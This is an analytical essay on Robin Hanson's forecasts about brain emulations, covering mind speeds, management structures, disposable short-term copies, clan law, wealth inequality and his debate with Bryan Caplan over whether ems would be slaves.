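If an hour of thought costs about the same at any speed, how fast an emulation runs depends mostly on its work. An emulation that controls a small machine with quick movements needs a fast mind, while one that steers a supertanker can be slow. Two groups racing to finish a piece of software would both run as fast as they could, spend a great deal of money and be done in an instant. Emulations who deal with humans would stay near human speed. Since people who often talk to each other do best at similar speeds, Hanson expects speeds to cluster into classes.

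Hanson says that "Fast is basically high class, high status." Members of the faster classes would tend to be older in subjective years, richer and better at winning arguments, and they would be the bosses and host the meetings. The economics is less simple, because an emulation at speed 16 earns 16 times as much per calendar day for the same hourly wage but also pays 16 times as much for hardware. It has more to save in total, but it waits 16 times as long in subjective time for the interest. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast uploads, making saving less attractive. The link between speed and status is probably most reliable for bosses, who have power over others for reasons besides their speed.

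Leisure would also be fast. Hanson gives the example of a worker who takes a whole day off and is back in two minutes, so colleagues barely notice the absence. This requires running at 720 times human speed. If cost is proportional to speed, those two minutes cost no more than a day at normal speed. One fast machine could in principle give 720 workers a day off each, one after another, every day.

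Hanson also said that if the economy doubled every week by the clock, fast minds might experience a millennium or more between doublings. A thousand years contain about 52,000 weeks, so these minds would have to run at about 52,000 times human speed. At 256 times human speed, the economy would double about every five subjective years, which is faster than anything humans have known. If the economy doubled monthly instead, minds running at 12,000 times human speed would experience a millennium between doublings.

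In the book, Hanson expects ems to lose their mental flexibility and retire within a few subjective centuries. For an em running at 52,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in about two days. The economy would grow by only about a fifth over that working life, so it would feel very stable to the em.

Ordinary computers would seem to slow down too. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a processor with three billion cycles per second would seem to run at three million, about the speed of a home computer from around 1980. Hanson expects ems to rely more on parallel software and much less on programs that have to run one step at a time.

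### The firm with 341 employees

Speed also matters within organisations. Hanson describes, for example, a firm in which every four workers have a boss, every four bosses have a boss above them, and so on up to the top. A firm with 256 workers then needs 64 line bosses, 16 bosses above them, then 4, then 1, for a total of 341 people. The people near the top spend most of their time in meetings and still find it hard to coordinate the rest.

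A single emulation running at speed 21 could replace the top 21 bosses (16 + 4 + 1). It would manage the 64 line bosses directly, and they would speed up temporarily to meet with it. An hour's conversation would take just under three minutes of clock time. Because this boss would need fewer meetings with other bosses, Hanson expects large firms to be easier to coordinate, and firms therefore to be larger.

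The arrangement saves no computing, since one mind at speed 21 uses as much as 21 minds at speed 1, but it removes two layers of management. If the fast boss spent all day with subordinates, each line boss would get about 20 minutes per clock hour, compared with 15 from an ordinary boss with four subordinates. The fast boss would also know first-hand what all 64 had said. But a single mind would have to do work that 21 people with different skills had shared, and it would age 21 years every calendar year. Hanson has elsewhere imagined one very fast em filling the top thousand or more management jobs in a big organisation and owning a good part of it, which would reduce conflict between managers and owners.

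In a 2012 online discussion of a longer version of the talk, one viewer asked why the workers shouldn't run fast too. Sixteen workers, four line bosses and a chief executive, all at speed 16, could do the same work in the same time. This smaller firm would need to keep only 21 minds in memory, compared with 321 in Hanson's firm. Total computing would be almost the same, at 336 units of human speed instead of 341.

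Hanson replied that faster ems have to be closer together to talk naturally, which puts them on more expensive land, so they wouldn't want to run faster than their work required. The viewer objected that even fast ems on cheap land should have millions of others to talk to, and could slow down for the occasional distant conversation. Hanson answered that each task involves particular people, and that most tasks have to be done at a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner. A second viewer pointed out that a firm might need 256 different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages. A third noted that real computers often use several slow processors where one fast one would do, and the first viewer conceded that a 21-fold difference in speed might not be totally implausible.

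The reply about timing is persuasive for work that depends on outside events, such as serving human customers or minding a slow machine, but much less so for a team whose members mostly work with each other. A team of 16 has 120 pairs who might need to talk, and a team of 256 has 32,640. The book comes closer to the viewer's position here. Its managers and programmers run fast, and a very fast individual or small team might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system.

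The complaint about memory looks weaker. Hanson assumes in the book that costs stay proportional to speed even at a millionth of human speed, which means storing a mind must cost very little compared with running it. He also expects that ems could afford to archive a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. If he is right, keeping 300 extra minds in memory would add little to the firm's costs.

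### Tiny bosses and virtual offices

At the Summit, a man in the audience found the idea of tiny, very fast bosses strange and asked where the circuitry to run them would go. He thought very fast emulations would exist entirely in software and compete for processor cores near other important cores, like New York City compressed into a server room.

Hanson largely agreed. He imagined only about 20% of work being done in physical bodies, whose size would depend on the job, perhaps very small for a nano-factory and very large for a supertanker. Most work would happen in virtual offices, where a boss would look the same size as everyone else. Fast minds would still be recognisable by their premium hardware and locations. If a boss chose a tiny body to match their speed, subordinates would need tiny bodies too when they met, so Hanson expected them to still respect the boss.

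A viewer of the longer talk doubted that workers on near-subsistence wages could afford comfortable offices, given how much computing power and artwork even an unconvincing video game takes. Hanson replied that a dirty hut costs as much to simulate as a mansion, and that employers might well spend an extra 0.1% of the cost of running a brain on better surroundings if productivity rose by more than that. Company would be harder to fake, because in the book he expects intelligent simulated characters to be too expensive for most virtual worlds. Work also limits what an office can look like. The surroundings mustn't distract the worker too much and, as Hanson noted in 1994, they have to reflect whatever physical objects or software the worker is dealing with.

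### The speeds the book settles on

In the talk, Hanson discusses speeds from 1 to 16 million times human speed but doesn't say which would be common. In the book, he treats 1,000 times human speed, the figure he gave io9, as typical, and he spaces the clumps of speeds about eight times apart instead of sixteen.

Two of the book's other claims help explain the choice. Ems much faster than this could not talk naturally across a whole city, and slower ones would see their jobs change before their careers ended. With monthly doubling, an em at speed 1,000 lives about 83 subjective years per doubling, longer than most human careers.

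The estimate is loose. *Variations*, another chapter of the book, puts the common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or 250 to 4,000 times. The first ems would run at close to human speed, and most would move to the faster speed early in the era. Typical speeds might then slowly fall, because signals would take longer to cross growing cities.

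## Who is copied, how copies live and what the law does

### A few hundred originals

Hanson expects the firms that pay to scan people to choose the best workers they can find, people who are smart, conscientious and quick to adapt to life as an emulation. Because each original can be copied to fill any number of jobs, very few are needed, "maybe 300" out of seven billion humans. In a population of a trillion ems, the average clan (all the copies of one original) would then have more than three billion members.

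The first people to be copied might keep their lead, because their copies would already have experience when copies of other people arrived. Employers would have little use for children, since they could retrain copies of adults. They might also want more women than men, or the reverse. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson raises the number of clans that earn most wages to about 1,000 and compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects typical ems to be married, religious and at their best in the morning, because people like that tend to be more productive.

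Hanson thinks that with so few originals, society might feel like a band of foragers, in which everybody knows everybody. You walk into a meeting and see George, one of trillions of Georges. You have never met this one, but you know his history and what he likes. The familiarity would have limits, because copies drift apart after they split. Alexander imagines airline pilots in a bar who have met hundreds of Elon Musks, but these Musks branched off fifteen years before the ones the pilots know. Foragers also knew who owed them a favour, and you couldn't work that out about this George from his temperament.

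### The errand, the software project and the plumber

Unlike a human life, an em's life can branch. In Hanson's simplest case, an em makes a short-term copy to stand in line at a government office. The copy finishes the errand in an hour or a day and then ends, while the original continues.

His second example is a software developer who designs the main modules of a large system, then splits into one copy per module. Each copy designs the parts of its module and splits again. When the parts work, most of the copies end and one stays to test the larger piece. This repeats until one person is left, who wrote the whole system but remembers writing only part of it. If he split four ways twice, sixteen copies wrote code, and because nobody can merge black-box minds, the survivor remembers a sixteenth of the work. He has to read the rest as he would read code by a colleague who thinks exactly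 as he does.

The plumber has the strangest life. Every morning he becomes a thousand copies, each of whom does a two-hour job. Then 999 of them end and one takes the rest of the day off. That one remembers a life of two-hour working days, about 8% of his time. The copies together work 2,000 hours, and the survivor has 22 more hours of leisure and sleep, so the share of work in all the hours they live is

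2,000 / (2,000 + 22) = 98.9%

If ems worked eight hours a day, an employer who wanted 2,000 hours of plumbing would have to run 250 of them for a full day each, or 6,000 hours in all. With the twelve-hour workdays that Hanson expects in the book, the total would be 4,000 hours. The plumber's arrangement is therefore two to three times cheaper, which matches the saving the book gives for short-term copies.

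The saving means that workers keep less experience. The surviving plumber would need almost 14 years to build up 10,000 hours of plumbing that he remembers, and by then his copies would have done ten million hours. Hanson acknowledges in the book that short-term copies give up chances to learn, and he told a commenter on Econlib that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. He still expects short-term copies to do most em work, often in tasks of about an hour.

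In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the institute that ran the Summit, suggested saving a worker's mind at its sharpest, running a fresh copy for each short task and deleting the copy when it finished. He thought this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour.

### Would copies accept ending?

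Hanson told the Summit that the copy wouldn't mind, because "it was you who split off an hour ago" and you get more done this way. In his 1994 essay, he compared the loss to forgetting a party because you were too drunk.

That comparison suits the main line, who is alive and lacks a few memories, much better than it suits the copy, since nobody will continue from where the copy is now. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. He also cites a survey about Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive, and slightly fewer thought that you die. But the traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the last moment, whereas the plumber's copy has only siblings, as Shulman points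 out. So you could be willing to use the teletransporter and still regard the end of a two-hour copy as a death.

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) adds that later discoveries could change people's minds about identity. Before genetics, being a child's father may have been only a matter of acting as one and being accepted as one. Biologists then discovered genetic fatherhood, which many people care about a great deal. A theory of consciousness might similarly persuade people that nobody can have more than one successor.

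Hanson's argument works even if the copies are wrong about this. Ems who dread ending will turn down such work and the others will take it, so after many rounds of copying nearly all ems will be relaxed about ending. This is a good argument about how ems would behave, but it leaves open whether ending harms them. If the plumber is wrong about identity, 999 people die every day without objecting. He also consents in the morning, before he knows which copy he will be, and a copy may feel differently two hours later. Hanson seems to allow for this, since he says that frequent endings "might be stressful for them".

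Kent asks whether running exactly the same life many times is worth more than running it once. The plumber's thousand copies go to a thousand different houses, so answering no would not be a reason to count them as one. The copies spend 99% of their hours working, so their welfare depends mostly on how they feel about plumbing. Alexander suggests that workers who remember almost nothing but leisure would start each job in a good mood.

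### Slow retirement and teams

Hanson suggests that ems who find endings hard could retire at a thousandth of the usual speed, which is very cheap and lets them watch the future rush by. Alexander gives an example in which a full-speed em costs $100 a year to run. An em with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, which is the interest on $10 at 1%.

Retiring every short-term copy would get more expensive every day. The plumber's 999 retirees from a single day cost as much to run as one full-speed mind, and another 999 join them each day. He and his working copies live a total of 2,022 hours a day, which takes the computing of about 84 full-speed minds, so after 84 days the retirees would cost as much to run as the whole business. They would have to run even slower, or most would have to end.

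Slow minds also live through more history for each year they experience. An em who worked at 1,000 times human speed would spend retirement at human speed, and if the age of em lasts only a year or two, as Hanson guesses, the retirement might last no longer. He says in the book that the instability of em civilisation limits how long retirees can expect to live.

Copying also complicates friendships. If there are five of you and three of your friend, it isn't clear who should invite whom to a party, and the copy you confided in yesterday may be gone. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams of a hundred or a thousand ems, whose friends and lovers are on the same team, and to end or retire them together. A team would usually have only one member from each clan. In the book, he expects this mainly where many identical teams do the same work, while ems in rarer jobs would be copied, ended or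 retired individually.

Ending a team together leaves nobody behind to grieve, but it doesn't make the end any better for its members. The plumber doesn't fit this pattern unless employers copy his friends along with him. Otherwise, 999 copies of him end each morning away from his friends, who spend the afternoon with the one copy that survives.

### Comfort on a low wage

Hanson put the cost of better virtual surroundings at 0.1% of the cost of running a brain, but this did not settle whether poor ems could live comfortably. The viewer who had doubted it thought competition would eventually cut even small luxuries. Another viewer suggested that poor ems might live in palaces that looked, sounded and smelled slightly wrong. Hanson replied that it wasn't clear that the detail an em could get for 0.1% would be unpleasant.

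Hanson is probably right that ems could bear the expense of their surroundings. In a review, Bayesian Investor asked whether wages "near subsistence" would be 50% above the minimum or 1%, and thought that Hanson hinted at 50%. Even at 1%, the surroundings would take only a tenth of what ems earned above the minimum. Bayesian Investor also suggested that ems could equally well be described as rich people with high living expenses.

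Caplan raised a more serious problem on Econlib. Hanson writes in the book that poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or grime. But whoever controls the simulation can make it horrible as easily as pleasant, and Caplan asked why owners wouldn't threaten ems with those things to make them work harder.

### How rich the richest would be

Hanson describes inequality with a power law. In its standard form, the number of units (cities, say, or fortunes) larger than some size x is

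N(>x) = C / x^α

where C is a constant. The exponent α determines whether most of the total is in small units or large ones. When you move up to units ten times as large, the total they hold changes by a factor of 10^(1−α). If α is 1, the factor is 1, so towns of 10,000 to 100,000 people together hold as many people as cities of 100,000 to a million. If α is 1.5, each tenfold range holds about a third as much as the range below it, and most of the total is in small units. If α is 0.5, each range holds about three times as much as the one below, and a few giants have nearly everything.

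According to Hanson, firms, cities and nations have an α of about 1, while personal wealth is distributed more equally. He attributes the difference to lifespan, since a firm can keep growing for centuries, but a rich person dies and the heirs rarely repeat the success. In 2012 the richest person had about $50 billion, or 0.02% of the world's wealth. Ems need not die, so Hanson projected that in an imagined 2070 the richest would own 3%, a share 150 times as large.

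Hanson says only that he used "some simple stats", but the power law comes close to both figures. If α is 1, the second-largest fortune is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on. With N owners, the largest share is then about 1/(ln N + 0.58), or 3.3% for ten trillion ems. For seven billion humans and an α of 1.5, the richest person's share is 0.017%. The forecast therefore seems to be a guess that ems' fortunes will be distributed like the sizes of today's firms. Raising α from 1 to just 1.1 would cut the richest em's share to 0.6%.

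Hanson is more cautious in the book. He writes that indefinite lifespans *can* increase wealth inequality, and he expects individual wages to be more equal than today's. He also expects clans to act as financial units. If 300 clans pooled their members' wealth and α were 1, the largest would own about 16% of the total.

### Clans, stolen minds and free copying

If a short-term copy commits a crime and then ends, nobody is left to punish. Hanson proposes holding the rest of the clan responsible, so its members police one another to protect their reputation. In 1994 he called this viable but perhaps not the best rule, and suggested copies could insure themselves against one another's fines. Lenders could also turn away anybody whose clan included a deliberate defaulter.

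Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families. But in a clan of three billion, most members would know nothing about the offender except what he was like. Hanson also thinks ems would need strong rules against clan favouritism, which suggests that the loyalty that makes clans easy to govern would also make them harder for outsiders to live with.

Hanson expects ems to be obsessed with mind theft. A thief could interrogate or torture a stolen copy, or make it compete with its owner, who would lose the value of years of training. In the 1994 essay he imagined millions of pirated copies tortured into slavery "in various hidden corners", and uploads with skulls rigged to self-destruct. A viewer of the longer talk complained that the scenario needed near-perfect security, which Hanson covered on a single slide. Hanson reminded Caplan on Overcoming Bias that in *The Age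 of Em* he points to operating systems that engineers can prove secure.

As one remedy, some ems might let anyone copy them, with a few restrictions, and do any job for the price of the hardware. Few would bother to steal such a mind, and everybody else could charge only for being better than the free alternative. But an em that did this would give up its livelihood, and it would still have no protection against torture unless somebody enforced the restrictions.

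### Clans that sacrifice their members

Shulman expected some clans to become much more tightly knit than the ones Hanson described. He called them superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A superorganism could train a million copies, each in a different way, then keep the best and delete the others. It could replace its workers with fresh copies of a saved state before their loyalties drifted. Its members wouldn't undercut one another, so it could recover the cost of training without patents. Because wages would be close to subsistence, a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for hardware until most ems belonged to one.

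Shulman also considered a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Self-concerned ems would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as ordinary deletion and refill its ranks on captured hardware. Loyal copies could also serve as police, perhaps one for every other resident, and enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

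In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that property, contracts and trade would achieve most of these gains more cheaply. An em can agree, before it is copied, that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay. He argued that in nature and in business, loyalty is strong in small groups but weak in large ones. A clan that keeps resetting its members also loses what they have learned in different jobs. He granted that copies of one highly trained em would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

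The point about learning is strong for long jobs, but Hanson expects most em work to be hour-long tasks. The copies doing those tasks end anyway, so a superorganism loses nothing extra by resetting them. Contracts need somebody to enforce them when a copy changes its mind, whereas a devoted copy ends willingly. Hanson has the better case against a single clan taking over the world, but the plumber in his example already behaves much like one of Shulman's ems.

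### Slaves, debtors or free workers

Hanson mentions slavery only briefly. He says a new copy might receive a gift of resources, take out a loan and disappear if it can't repay, or be a slave, and that most of his predictions hold in every case. This is plausible for growth, mind speeds and the layout of cities, since somebody has to pay for the hardware whether or not the worker is free. But slaves would own no fortunes, run no clans and retire only if their owners allowed it, so his predictions about those things are less likely to hold for them.

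Caplan (2016) thinks that most ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality. He argues that the law wouldn't protect ems because most people wouldn't see them as human. People would also choose whom to copy, and they would pick docile workers. Free labour has an advantage when owners can't tell how much a worker is capable of, but copying removes that advantage. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record what they achieved and then torture any later copy that did worse. Caplan notes in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile workers also cost less to own, because nobody has to spend resources frightening them. He considers this a great outcome for humans because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

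Their dispute produced a rough test of Hanson's claim. Caplan (2016) had said that if ems were docile slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan checked pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and lowered his estimate to 80%. Hanson set aside a few quotations as misread or impossible to judge, and counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 arose because Caplan pictured ems as robot-like, and two more because he thought they would own nothing. So about 40% of the 19 claims depended on whether ems were docile slaves. A majority did not, but it was smaller than "most of these predictions" suggests, and the sample is tiny.

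Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* that slave owners historically used pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing or picking cotton. In complex jobs, where motivation matters and sabotage is easy, they usually gave slaves more freedom and a share of the proceeds, or let them work as debtors. Since em jobs would be complex, he argued, debt should serve employers about as well as slavery. He added that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) called some statements in Hanson's historical review "simply wrong". The Southern figure is certainly wrong, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860.

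Hanson also argued in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have to be killed against their will. This is a good reply for them, but it offers less protection to their copies, who can't take back the decision to be scanned.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey doubted that humans could supervise such workers. An owner who checked once a day would see a typical em once every three or four years of the em's time, about as often as shipowners once saw sailors on the longest voyages. An owner could hire fast ems as overseers, but McCluskey expected em managers to sympathise with em workers.

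On docility, Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who were robot-like, and said that research on productivity doesn't show such workers to be better. But that research mostly covers people who can resign. As Caplan had observed, an employer who hurts free workers loses them, so the rarity of pain in modern offices is weak evidence of how it would work on people who can't leave. Hanson's own 1994 essay partly supports Caplan. It predicted that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". It also said that if torture helped to reshape uploads' values, somebody somewhere would probably use it, though Hanson doubted that anyone would need to. Alexander thought that an employer who controlled a worker's reward centres would have more power than any slave owner.

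Hanson conceded that he couldn't offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery wouldn't change. He also noted that copying removes one of the usual limits on slavery, because if the law allowed it and one productive em was enslaved, copies of that em could fill every job where slavery was profitable.
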